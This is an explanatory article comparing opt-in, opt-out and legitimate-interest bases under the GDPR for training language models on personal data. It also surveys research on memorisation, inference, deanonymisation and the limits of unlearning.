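# Consent models for training large language models on personal data: opt-in, opt-out and legitimate interest compared

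## How personal data reaches a language model and who is asked

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. To build one, a company needs an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about people, including their names, opinions, jobs, quarrels and illnesses. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, in force since 2018, covers such material. It defines personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable living person, including information that person has published.

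Companies that train on personal data justify it in three main ways. Some use a person's data only after that person agrees through a clear act (opt-in). Some use it by default and stop if the person refuses (opt-out). Others claim a legitimate interest in training that outweighs the person's own interests, which doesn't require consent. Which of these a company can use depends heavily on how it obtained the data.

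### Training, and where the text comes from

Training usually has two stages, and personal data can enter at either. In pre-training, the developer trains the model to predict each next word in a huge body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions) that determine its output, to make the correct word more likely. The resulting model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training on a smaller, chosen set of text, such as sample conversations, until the model answers questions the way the developer wants.

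A trained model contains no list of posts that someone could look up. Information from the training data may still remain "absorbed" in its parameters, according to *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's data protection authorities agree on common guidance. Users can sometimes extract this information, a problem known as memorisation, so the Board refused to treat every trained model as anonymous. The timing of any choice matters because, as the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) acknowledge, developers cannot easily delete personal data from a model once they have trained it.

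Training text comes from several sources. *Large language models and data protection*, an explainer by the London campaign group Privacy International, describes ready-made collections of web pages such as Common Crawl and The Pile, developers' own scraping (automated copying of web pages), and paid licences such as OpenAI's deal with the discussion site Reddit. *Privacy Matters* (2023), a statement by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, lists public web pages, licensed data and material from the company's own products. A later Meta statement adds people's interactions with its AI features.

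First-party data is data that a company gets from its own users, such as chats, posts and uploads. Third-party data comes from elsewhere, for instance from scraping, and usually without any contact with the data subjects, the people whom the data is about. The EDPB opinion defines first-party data slightly more narrowly, as data that the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data and is legally responsible for it) collected from the data subjects themselves. The two definitions classify most data the same way, but when a user writes about somebody else, the data about that other person is first-party only under the first definition.

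### A forum post from 2009

Suppose that in 2009 a woman used a nickname to write on a cycling forum about losing her job, and named her town and the local firm she had worked for. The GDPR can still apply to the post despite the nickname if someone could work out who she is.

The forum's operator holds the post. Years later a crawler, a program that follows links and copies the pages it finds, reaches the forum. The crawler's operator may have given it narrow criteria, such as pages on one topic, or may have let it follow every link. The EDPB warns that in the second case the operator may have little idea what personal data it is collecting. Software then removes page code, duplicates and low-quality pages, and stores the rest as a training set. The organisation that scrapes and the one that trains are often different, and each is then, in principle, responsible for its own processing. At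 least two organisations besides the forum may now hold a copy of the post, and its author has never dealt with either.

The developer could ask the forum's operator for a licence or check the site's robots.txt, a file in which the operator tells automated crawlers what they may collect. It has no practical way to ask the author. It also cannot treat the operator's silence as her agreement, because the EDPB's guidelines state explicitly that a missing robots.txt file does not amount to consent.

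One example in the guidelines closely resembles this post. A developer collects social media pages and forum discussions going back 20 years, without direct identifiers, from thousands or millions of people. Contacting them all would take disproportionate effort, so the developer may instead publish a notice on its website, combined with safeguards such as excluding pages that identify people directly. The EDPB contrasts this with a closed group of 5,000 people who posted in the last two years under full names and email addresses. Here the developer should inform each person, but this duty doesn't require asking for their consent. The guidelines are still a draft, on which the EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026, so the details may change.

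The woman who wrote the 2009 post is therefore not asked, and she will probably never see a notice. The same is true of a former colleague she named and anyone who replied to her. Nobody who posted in 2009 could have had this use in mind, and Privacy International says people would not have expected it before 2022.

### A public post on a social platform

A platform that trains on its own users' posts can ask them much more easily, because it holds the posts, knows which account wrote each one, and can reach the author through the app or by email.

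By September 2023, Meta had already used public Facebook and Instagram posts, including photos, to train the models behind its first generative features. For its plans in Europe it provided an objection form, and Meta's *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (2024) promised to honour every objection received before training began. Meta resumed the project the next year, when its *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) announced training on adults' public posts and comments in the EU and on their exchanges with the Meta AI chatbot, with notices in the app and by email. Fortune (2025) reported that training would start on 27 May and that the notices would link to the objection form. Meta planned to inform users and let them refuse, but did not ask for their consent before using their data.

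Those notices went to account holders, but posts often include other people. Fortune also reported that Meta could continue processing information about users who appear in someone else's public image or whom another person mentions. The trade site PPC Land quoted the company's acknowledgement that this extends to people without an account and could include children who appear in other people's uploads. People without an account can use a separate form for data that Meta obtained from the web or under licence, but it requires more detailed information and supporting documents, according to the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Meta starts AI training* (2025).

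Another company can also scrape the same post from the public page, as with the forum post. The post is then third-party data in that company's hands, and an objection that the author lodged with Meta has no effect there. Whether data is first-party or third-party therefore depends on who holds it.

### A chat about a friend's illness

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to support a friend, whom he names, who has been diagnosed with multiple sclerosis. The chatbot's provider has the conversation and can easily ask the man for permission before training on it, but it cannot ask the friend, who does not know the conversation exists.

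The user cannot agree on the friend's behalf. Article 6 of the GDPR refers to the data subject's consent to the processing of "his or her personal data", and the UK GDPR keeps this wording. The chat is first-party data under one definition, because it came from the company's own user, but not under the other, because the information about the friend did not come from him. Even a perfectly run opt-in would ask only the user, although the friend has more to lose.

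A diagnosis is also special category data, a class that includes data on health, politics, religion, ethnicity and sexuality. Article 9 GDPR forbids processing such data unless an exception applies in addition to the usual legal ground. One exception covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but something told to a friend in confidence would hardly qualify. The EDPB opinion also cites a 2023 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice on data that a company collects in bulk and cannot separate. Under that ruling, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban unless an exception applies. This rule is very demanding for an archive of chats. The Board's draft on scraping would soften it for sensitive data that a developer picks up incidentally and tries to keep out. The draft does not deal with data that a company already holds from its own users, so it is unclear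 how far the same leniency would extend to chats.

The friend's own settings may not help either. Meta stated in 2023 that it does not train on private messages unless someone in the conversation shares them with its AI, so one participant can make the others' messages available for training. Naidu (2025) noted in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that, under Facebook's revised privacy policy of December 2025, the company also records what other people tell its AI about a user.

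France's data protection authority, the CNIL, considers a similar case in *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026). An online coaching platform wants to fine-tune a chatbot on exchanges between clients and their coaches. The clients expect confidentiality, so the platform must get their consent. The example does not mention the relatives and colleagues whom clients presumably discuss with their coaches.

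### The six legal bases

Before processing personal data, a controller must have at least one of the six legal bases in Article 6 GDPR. In plain words, close to those of the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Lawful processing*, they are:

- **Consent:** the person has agreed to this use.
- **Contract:** the controller needs the data to carry out a contract with the person, or to take steps that the person requested before signing one.
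- **Legal obligation:** a law compels the controller to process the data.
- **Vital interests:** the processing is necessary to protect someone's life.
- **Public task:** the controller is carrying out a task in the public interest.
- **Legitimate interest:** the controller or someone else has a genuine interest that makes the processing necessary, and the person's own interests and rights do not override it.

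The law does not rank the legal bases for processing personal data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), on legitimate interest, warn controllers against treating that basis as a last resort or choosing it automatically because it seems less constraining.

Four of the six legal bases, though, mostly don't apply to commercial training. CNIL's *Ensuring the lawfulness of the data processing* (2024) explains why for three of them and does not discuss the fourth, vital interests, in this context. A contract is a valid basis only if the processing is objectively necessary to perform it, and a chatbot can answer a user's question without its provider training a later model on the exchange. Legal obligations are seldom specific enough to require anyone to develop an AI system. A public task must be assigned by a legal text, which is why the CNIL's example is a French government unit and not a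 company.

That leaves consent and legitimate interest, and the choice between them depends largely on which of the three routes the data took. According to CNIL's *AI system development* (2026), consent often suits data that a company collects directly from people, if they can refuse without harm such as losing the service. The EDPB considers consent "most probably" unavailable for scraped data, since the scraper cannot identify and ask everyone. Privacy International calls legitimate interest the only possible legal basis for training language models, but argues that indiscriminate scraping fails its conditions. If that is right, the developer who scraped the 2009 post would have to leave it out, because it has nobody to ask for consent.

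### A choice design is not a legal ground

Opt-in and opt-out are ways of offering people a choice about their data, and they differ in what happens to the data of someone who does nothing. Legitimate interest is a legal ground for processing the data at all. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground whatever choice it offers. Much of the confusion about this subject comes from treating the three as alternatives of the same kind.

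Under Recital 32 of the GDPR, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity do not constitute consent. JD Supra's *Chapter 8*, from a legal handbook on the GDPR, adds that failing to opt out does not either. A company that trains on the data of everyone who has not refused therefore cannot claim that they consented. It normally relies on legitimate interest instead, as PPC Land reported of Meta's 2025 policy. The public calls the right to object to such processing, set out in Article 21 GDPR, an opt-out.

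Facebook and Instagram users who miss the deadline to object have not approved Meta's use of their posts. Meta may use the posts only if its claim of legitimate interest holds. Even official notices get this wrong. In 2025, the Icelandic public information site Ísland.is told users that if Meta received no objection, the processing "is deemed approved".

Suppose ten million users ignore a notice about training. A company that relies on consent cannot use any of their data, but one that relies on legitimate interest may use all of it if the training passes a three-part test of interest, necessity and balance. The training must pass this test even if nobody objects.

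The right to object is also narrower than a typical opt-out button suggests, because the CNIL notes that people must give reasons relating to their particular situation. A form that accepts refusals without reasons goes beyond this right. Both the CNIL and the EDPB list such a "discretionary" right, which people can use before collection or training starts, among the safeguards that can help a company pass the balancing part of the legitimate interest test.

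In the United States, by contrast, no general federal law requires a company to establish a legal basis before it trains on personal data, so where a company offers an opt-out, the opt-out may be the only protection. A person who never finds the setting is not protected by a balancing test either. Elsewhere, a company may offer no choice at all. *Facebook and Instagram are using your posts to train generative AI* (Gelling, 2024) reported that Meta was using posts going back to 2007 and gave New Zealanders no way to opt out, in the same month that it was advertising its objection form to Europeans.

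Applied to the two kinds of data, the three models look like this:

| Model | First-party data (the platform post, the chat) | Third-party data (the forum post) |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Workable: the company can ask its user, though not the friend whom the user mentions | Rarely workable: the company has no contact with the authors |
| Opt-out | An account setting or objection form, usually with a notice to users | A form that people must find for themselves, or a robots.txt file, which the site's operator controls |
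| Legitimate interest | Meta's ground for public posts in the EU, with a right to object; harder to defend for confidential exchanges | The usual ground for scraping in the EU, with a right to object that few authors know they could use |

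## The privacy harms of training and why they are hard to undo

Training on personal data can harm people through the dataset, which others may copy and read, and through what the model produces about them. The model may reproduce a personal detail from the data, infer one from indirect clues or state a false one. Companies that train on chats also have a reason to keep them, and sometimes to let people read them. The evidence is much stronger for some of these harms than for others, and refusing to take part protects against only some of them.

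### Personal details in scraped datasets

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough recent audit of a scraped dataset, examined DataComp CommonPool, a public set of 12.8 billion captioned images taken from Common Crawl's copies of the web between 2014 and 2022. The auditors downloaded a random 0.1% of it, then ran software that reads text inside images and a tool that flags names, card numbers and similar details. The tool often flagged random digits as account numbers, so the auditors checked the results by hand and counted only what they could confirm.

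An audit of a sample from a training dataset found credit cards, passports, driving licences, social security numbers and birth certificates, some of them belonging to children. Based on the sample, the full dataset contains an estimated 136,000 or more images of résumés. The dataset's creators had used software to blur faces, but it missed an estimated 100 million or more. The true numbers are probably higher, because the audit covered mainly English text and automated detection tools miss a good deal.

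CommonPool is for training image models, so these counts do not apply to the text that language models learn from. However, much of that text also comes from Common Crawl, and CommonPool's captions contained personal data too. In 142 samples, the caption gave a full name together with sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, although many of the people were celebrities.

A dataset exposes people's data even if no model memorises it. Users downloaded the DataComp sets 2.2 million times, and nobody can retrieve those copies. When one person found their medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier image set, one of its makers replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible, since the dataset held only links.

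One caption in CommonPool named a high-school student who had attended a queer event. The student had given an interview and a photo to a news site, presumably only for its article. Hong and colleagues connect such cases to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, under which privacy depends on whether information moves according to the norms of the setting where people shared it. A public page can therefore still carry expectations of privacy. Legal scholars add that public information that is scattered and hard to find has a "practical obscurity" that scraping destroys. On this view, the woman who wrote on a cycling forum in 2009 about losing her job lost that protection when a crawler copied her post, whatever a model later does with the text.

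### Memorisation

A model has memorised a passage if training has made it assign that passage an unusually high probability. The memorisation is extractable if someone can prompt the model to output the passage. Studies in 2021 and 2023 showed that this happens, and attackers obtained personal information from ChatGPT in this way. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) still cites this work as evidence that commercial models can reproduce training text almost word for word. But a match between output and training data does not by itself prove memorisation, because a good model can also complete a predictable sentence it has never seen.

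A model can reproduce text from its training data because it memorised the text or because the text is predictable. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured the difference using OLMo 2, an open model with public training data. They gave the model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data, and it produced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of them. The rate was about 1.84% for comparable passages from after the end of training, which the model cannot have memorised, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was predictability. When the model had to reproduce 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Longer matches are therefore rarer but much better evidence of memorisation.

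Cooper and colleagues set two conditions for extractable memorisation. The model must give the passage a higher probability than comparable unseen text, and someone must be almost certain to obtain it within a realistic number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. By the first condition alone, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book could be obtained word for word within 100,000 attempts. At a thousand attempts a second, the least probable memorised passage would take several times the age of the universe to obtain.

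*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) summarises research which found that larger models memorise more, as do models trained on repeated text. A bestseller quoted all over the web is therefore among the texts most likely to be memorised, and a forum post that exists in one place is among the least likely. For fine-tuning, however, *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that how often a personal detail appeared in the data was a poor predictor of whether the model memorised it, and that the rate of extraction varied with the language of the text.

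### What models reproduce about ordinary people

*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could reproduce email addresses and phone numbers found in the public web text used to train the mGPT family. The test covered 32 languages and gave each model the 100 tokens just before each address or number. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The smallest, with 560 million, completed about a fifth as many email addresses.

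Even these low figures overstate memorisation. Most successes came from prompts that revealed much of the answer, such as a name from which anyone could guess the address, or a fax number one or two digits away from the phone number. When the researchers excluded such prompts, the success rate fell to almost zero in every language. However, they tested models that are small by current standards, and today's largest models may well memorise more.

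Models may learn personal facts more reliably when those facts appear on many web pages. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) tested 15 models on 200 people with entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Half had a large presence on the web and half a small one. The study measured how often a model rated a person's true occupation, birthplace, citizenship, gender or language as more likely than 100 false alternatives, after correcting for what the name alone suggests. Llama 3.1 8B ranked the truth first in 38.8% of trials for the well-known people and 22.4% for the lesser-known ones.

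This is an easier test than the one Luo and colleagues used, because the model only has to rank the true answer above the alternatives, not produce it. Even the lesser-known people had a Wikidata entry, which the cyclist almost certainly lacks. The two studies suggest that models seldom reproduce an ordinary person's contact details, and that the risk rises the more often a fact appears on the web.

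### Inferring what a person never wrote

Models can also infer personal details that nobody stated. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a post that complains about traffic near the "Industrial Area roundabout" and the price of karak, a spiced tea, and recalls watching the opening of the 2010 Asian Games after school. The post doesn't mention a city or an age, but its details point to someone in Doha aged about 28 to 33. Staufer cites an earlier experiment in which large models predicted traits such as location, gender and income from Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy.

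Language models also threaten pseudonyms. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports that publicly available models linked large numbers of pseudonymous accounts to real people, more effectively than older methods. The researchers doubt that providers can block this, because the steps involved (summarising, searching and ranking) look harmless. A woman who posted under a nickname but named her town and former employer is probably in more danger from this than from a model that recites her post.

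Keeping a person's post out of training does little to stop a model from inferring personal traits from it. Anyone can paste the post into a prompt, and if it mentions the Industrial Area roundabout, the model may infer where the author is because it has learned the roundabout's location from other people's writing. None of the three consent models gives people control over this kind of inference, since their own data need not be in the training set. Researchers have also given it little attention. It accounts for 5.8% of published work on AI privacy, according to *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025).

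It is often hard to tell from the outside whether a model has memorised a fact or inferred it. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) asked 303 people in 19 EU countries to enter their names into a tool that queried OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, about personal features they had chosen. Participants marked 45% of its top guesses as correct. Accuracy was 61% for details they had seen or put online and 32% for others, which fits memorisation. But accuracy was also much higher for people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, which fits inference.

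The guesses about sexual orientation were right more than 80% of the time, but guessing "heterosexual" for everyone would also score well. Staufer and Morehouse report that accuracy stayed fairly high for less common traits, but they call the analysis exploratory, and some of the groups with those traits contained only one person.

### False statements about real people

Participants in that study did not accept most of GPT-4o's top guesses as correct. It got the occupation right for 2 of 30 people who asked about it, the date of birth for 2 of 44 and a medical condition for none of 9. The tool has the model complete preset sentences about a named person, so these figures do not show how often such errors occur in ordinary chats. They do illustrate how a model generates a likely continuation whether or not its training data contained anything about the person. The resulting birthday or diagnosis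 can be false but look just like a true one.

An invented illness can harm a person as much as a leaked one, and it is harder to correct because there may be no source to amend. Nolte and colleagues describe complaints alleging that OpenAI failed to keep personal data accurate and to comply with requests for access and correction. Leaving someone's data out of training does not protect them from such errors either, and might make the errors more likely.

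### Stored chats and self-censorship

People paste medical records, payslips and personal stories into chatbots. A company that wants to train on these chats must keep them at least until the next training run, and the longer it stores them, the greater the risk of a breach or a use that the person did not foresee. Companies may also have staff or contractors read samples to rate answers or check for abuse, so someone who asks a chatbot about a friend's multiple sclerosis may be revealing it to a stranger.

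Some providers try to avoid this by having a model analyse conversations instead of a human. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) describes Anthropic's Clio, a system in which the company's Claude model summarises each conversation and checks the summary for private details. But the paper also shows that language models can fail to recognise ambiguous human names, so such a screen will miss some names.

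A model can also infer more about a user over repeated conversations, according to *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026). In *What LLMs Know About Their Users* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier commented on a readable profile that a chatbot had compiled from one user's history, and expected "a whole new world of intimate surveillance". This harm comes from storing chats, so a company that never trained on them could still cause it.

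It is difficult to say how often any of this hurts people. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to pick out 575,000 posts about AI harms from 5.7 million Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. The posts described several kinds of privacy violation, and complaints about breaches by AI agents grew over the period. But some posts express fears rather than experiences, Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and American, and in a manual check about three in ten of the selected posts did not belong. The collection is therefore better evidence of what kinds of harm people report than of how common those harms are.

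Self-censorship is the harm with the weakest evidence. Someone who expects a company to keep and reuse a question about an illness may decide not to ask it, and so miss an answer that could have helped. Rowe and colleagues count such anxieties as harms in themselves. One participant in Staufer and Morehouse's study said they did not need erasure because they were careful about what they made public. Fear of training may well silence some people, but the earlier research that Staufer and Morehouse review found that people still disclose health, financial and legal matters to chatbots, even though they consider these conversations more sensitive than email or social media.

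### Why deleting the data leaves the model unchanged

A search engine keeps an index of pages. If a person successfully asks Google to remove a result for their name, Google changes an entry and the link disappears. A language model has no such entry, only parameters that each passage in the training data shifted slightly. Deleting a passage from the dataset afterwards changes none of them. A developer who wants its influence out of the model has three options, which remove quite different things:

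| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from the start without the data | The influence of the deleted records on the new model | Copies of the same facts that nobody found, and older versions of the model still in use |
| Unlearning | Chosen information from the model's normal output, ideally its influence too | Often traces that a determined tester can recover |
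| Output filter | Chosen information from the answers that users see | Everything in the model |

Retraining is the most thorough remedy, but it costs so much that a developer is unlikely to do it for one request. A filter is cheap, but users can sometimes get around it, and it cannot protect anyone once the model's parameters are public, since others can run the model without it. The developer also has to keep a record of what the filter should block, which for personal data means keeping some of that data.

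Unlearning is meant to offer something in between. The developer trains the model a little further to make it less likely to produce the chosen information, while harming its other abilities as little as possible. But the developer must first know exactly what to remove, and Staufer points out that for most individuals nobody knows what a model has memorised.

In recent tests, the removed information has often come back. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, applied seven unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and then compressed the model by storing each parameter in four bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run. Information that had seemed gone reappeared, so an audit before compression would have missed the problem. None of the seven methods managed to remove information thoroughly, keep the model useful and withstand compression at the same time. A plausible reason is that unlearning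 changes the parameters only slightly, and rounding them to fit in four bits erases the change.

*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers with access to a model's internal workings recovered private details that unlearning had removed from its normal output. With one widely used method, more unlearning made more of the information recoverable, which suggests that the method hid the information rather than erasing it. Some settings resisted recovery but generally made the model less useful. Compressing the model had much less effect in these tests.

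Newer methods do better in some cases. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested its method on news articles and books, then compressed the model to four bits. On books, the scores for remaining memorisation did not rise. On news, the score for word-for-word recall rose from about 1 to 6, and the score for knowledge of the content rose from about 19 to 29. Resistance to recovery through compression does not rule out recovery by other means, and news and books are not the personal details of private individuals.

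### One person's choice can expose another

Even complete retraining to remove some people's data can make a model reveal other people's. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted real email addresses from the public archive of the company Enron into Wikipedia text, each address once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. They then prompted the model with 25,000 snippets of web text and noted which addresses it produced. They deleted those addresses from the data, repeated the fine-tuning and ran the same prompts. The new model produced addresses that the old one had not. No more appeared after four rounds of deletion.

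Deleting a random tenth of the addresses had a similar effect. To rule out chance, the researchers also trained five new models without deleting anything, and these revealed fewer distinct addresses than the models trained after deletions. The newly exposed addresses had apparently been close to being memorised already, and the models memorised them once the others were removed.

Adding data also puts other people at risk. When the researchers doubled the number of addresses in the data, the number they could extract rose from 57 to 283. Addresses that had been there from the start also became easier to extract, in one comparison by a factor of about 7.5. Shared names seem to be the main cause, since training on one John's address can lead the model to produce another John's. The model began to produce 177 addresses only some time after training on them. When the researchers removed text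 with overlapping names, it produced only 10 of those 177.

GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, and the experiments covered only email addresses, so the size of these effects in a current chatbot is unknown. But the effects undermine an assumption behind both opt-in and opt-out, that each person's choice affects only that person. Whether a user agrees to training or refuses, the choice may make a stranger's details easier to extract.

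### Is a trained model itself personal data?

European authorities disagree about whether a trained model counts as personal data. If it does, the GDPR applies to it even after the developer has deleted the training set, and anyone who stores, shares or fine-tunes the model needs a legal basis for doing so.

The data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark say that a language model does not store personal data. According to Nolte and colleagues, the authorities' view is that training turns text into probabilities and abstract mathematical representations. The Danish authority compares a model to a statistical report, which is not personal data even though it is compiled from individual answers.

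The EDPB wants regulators to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model qualifies only if nobody could extract that data by means reasonably likely to be used and its outputs do not relate to the people in the training set. Nolte and colleagues call this "a very high bar to clear".

Some argue that at least some language models are personal data. The GDPR covers information in any format, and a photo of an identifiable person is personal data even though nobody can read a face from the raw bytes of a JPEG file. By the same reasoning, if someone can retrieve a person's data from a model, the model contains that data, however the parameters encode it. Proponents cite estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training data word for word.

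Both sides accept that a model consists of numbers, but they disagree about whether it matters that people can sometimes turn those numbers back into the original text. The comparison with a statistical report seems weak, because nobody can recover long stretches of a respondent's answers from a table of averages, whereas Cooper and colleagues could recover an eighth of a novel from a model. But the results of Luo and colleagues suggest that there may be little to retrieve about most private individuals. A single model could well hold personal data about a celebrity and nothing recoverable about the cyclist, which favours the case-by-case approach.

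The GDPR's test of identifiability also depends on the cost and time needed to identify someone. A passage that would take longer than the age of the universe to extract can hardly meet that test, even if there is statistical proof that the model memorised it.

### What remains of the right to erasure

Article 17 GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. In the Hamburg authority's view, this right applies to the training set and stored chats but not to the model's parameters. If Nolte and colleagues are right that it can also apply to the model, a developer who receives an erasure request must either retrain the model or rely on unlearning methods that have repeatedly failed tests. Many developers would probably use a filter instead and leave the data out of the next version. The same difficulty arises when someone withdraws consent after training.

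Making the request is difficult too. Google receives about 47,000 requests a month to remove links from its results, and each names a specific web address. A person who writes to a model's developer has no such address to give, and may not know whether the model holds anything about them. In Staufer and Morehouse's study, 72% of participants wanted language models to erase or correct personal data generated about them, although they considered only 4% of the outputs they saw to be privacy violations. Nearly 70% had questions about how a request would work, most often how to submit one.

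Refusing before training avoids most of these difficulties, because the developer can leave the text out rather than search for its traces in a model. But people whose writing is scraped seldom learn of the training in time to refuse.

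## Opt-in consent before training

Under an opt-in model, a company that cannot reach someone, or gets no answer, has to leave that person's data out of training. Articles 4(11) and 7 of the GDPR require consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. According to the EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a short guide for organisations, consent is invalid if it fails any of the first four conditions. The company must be able to prove that it met them.

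### What a valid request looks like

The man who asked a chatbot how to support a friend with multiple sclerosis might have opened his account by clicking the only button on a screen that read "By continuing, you accept our terms and help us improve your experience". That click would not be valid consent to training. Under the EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent, a company cannot obtain consent through the same click as acceptance of its general terms. The Board also considers "improving users' experience" too vague a purpose, and presumes that consent is not free when a company makes it a non-negotiable part of the terms.

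A valid consent request would be separate from other terms. It would name the chatbot provider, state that the provider wants to train language models on the user's chats, describe the data and explain that the user can withdraw consent. The user would choose between "yes" and "no", with neither box ticked in advance, and the chatbot would work equally well either way. If the provider also wanted to use the chats for advertising, it would have to ask for that consent separately. For anything the user writes about their own health, the provider would normally need explicit consent, meaning an express statement that the user agrees to this use.

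If other organisations want to rely on the same consent, the request must name all of them. A developer can hardly name every organisation that might download a public dataset, so consent suits closed datasets much better.

### Consenting to uses that nobody can foresee

It is unclear how specifically a company can describe the uses of a general-purpose model. One model may draft letters, screen job applicants and write code, and its developer cannot list everything people will use it for. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines do not discuss language models, and their examples support two readings.

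On the lenient reading, the purpose is the training itself, and whoever later uses the model is responsible for that use. In one of the guidelines' examples, a user ticks a box to let a software maker use crash reports to improve its product. The Board accepts this consent even though the user cannot know what the improvements will be. But the Board uses the example to illustrate a clear act of agreement, not a specific purpose.

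On the strict reading, training a general-purpose model serves many purposes, and people would have to know what those are. The Board considers "future research" too vague without more detail. In another of its examples, a cable TV network that has consent to use viewing habits to recommend films needs new consent before it lets advertisers use the same data. The aim is to prevent "function creep", the gradual widening of uses after people have agreed.

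The company cannot predict every use of the model, but it knows whether it is building a general chatbot or a narrow tool, whether staff will read the chats and whether it plans to publish the model's parameters. It seems workable for the company to state these facts when it asks for consent and to ask again if they change. This fits the EDPB's position that consent is no longer valid when the processing changes considerably.

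The "informed" condition is harder to satisfy in substance. The Board's minimum list of what people must be told includes the company's identity, the purposes, the type of data and the right to withdraw. Daniel Solove objects in *Murky Consent* (2024) that this leaves out what people most need to know, which is how likely the processing is to harm them. For training, nobody could estimate that likelihood with much confidence, since researchers are still working out how much large models reproduce about private individuals. Simpler wording may not help either. Solove cites an experiment in which simplifying privacy notices had essentially no effect on how well people understood them.

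### When agreement is not free

Consent is not freely given if people lose something important by refusing. The EDPB gives the example of a photo-editing app that works only for users who agree to location tracking and targeted advertising, neither of which photo editing requires. A chatbot can likewise answer questions without its provider training on them, so a provider that turned away everyone who refused training would not have valid consent from those who agreed. The provider could not rely on the existence of a rival that does not train on chats, because the EDPB counts only alternatives from the same company.

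It is less clear whether companies may offer small rewards for consent. A retailer may offer tailored discounts to newsletter readers who share their shopping preferences, since those who later withdraw consent go back to receiving the general discounts. But when an app works only partly after a user withdraws access to motion data, the EDPB concludes that the consent was never valid and that the company must delete the data. A chatbot provider could therefore probably offer extra free messages in return for consent to training, but could not disable basic functions, such as saved chats, for people who refuse.

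A company's market power can also affect whether consent is freely given. In Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt (C-252/21), a dispute with Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether Facebook users could freely consent to Meta linking their accounts with data from its other services and from outside websites and apps. The 2023 ruling, reproduced on the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' page *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, held that a dominant position is an important factor but does not by itself make consent invalid. The company has to prove that people agreed freely.

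The CJEU reasoned that users of a dominant network may be unable to refuse consent without being disadvantaged, and that its operator can more easily impose conditions that are unnecessary for the service. Users must therefore be able to refuse particular kinds of processing without leaving the network. Meta also had to let them decide separately about data from Facebook and data from elsewhere, which they could not reasonably expect it to collect.

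The judgment does not deal with AI training. By the same reasoning, though, a dominant platform could ask users for consent to train on their data, provided that those who refuse keep their accounts and those who allow the use of their posts can still refuse the use of their browsing history.

### Consent or pay

The Court added that a company could offer an equivalent service to users who refuse, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". In November 2023 Meta began asking its European users either to accept personalised advertising or to pay. Three national regulators asked the EDPB whether large platforms could obtain valid consent this way. The EDPB's *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024) concluded that in most cases they cannot if paying is the only alternative to behavioural advertising, which relies on detailed profiles of users. The Board suggested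 a third, free version with advertising that uses less personal data or none. It was concerned that people who did not pay could lose a service that matters to their social or working lives, and that data protection would become a feature people have to buy.

The advertising trade body Alliance Digitale (2024) called this an expansive and unprecedented reading of the law, and said the Board had adopted it in unusual haste and without consulting those affected. It also pointed out that Hamburg's commissioner, whose office was one of the three that requested the opinion, had publicly distanced himself from it.

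In April 2025 the European Commission found that Meta's 2023 offer breached a different law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest platforms, known as gatekeepers. The law firm TLT explains that a gatekeeper must offer a less personalised but equivalent version to users who do not let it combine their data across its services. Meta had added an option with less personalised ads in November 2024, but the European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) objects that the option appeared late in the sequence of screens and was described in an unclear and slanted way.

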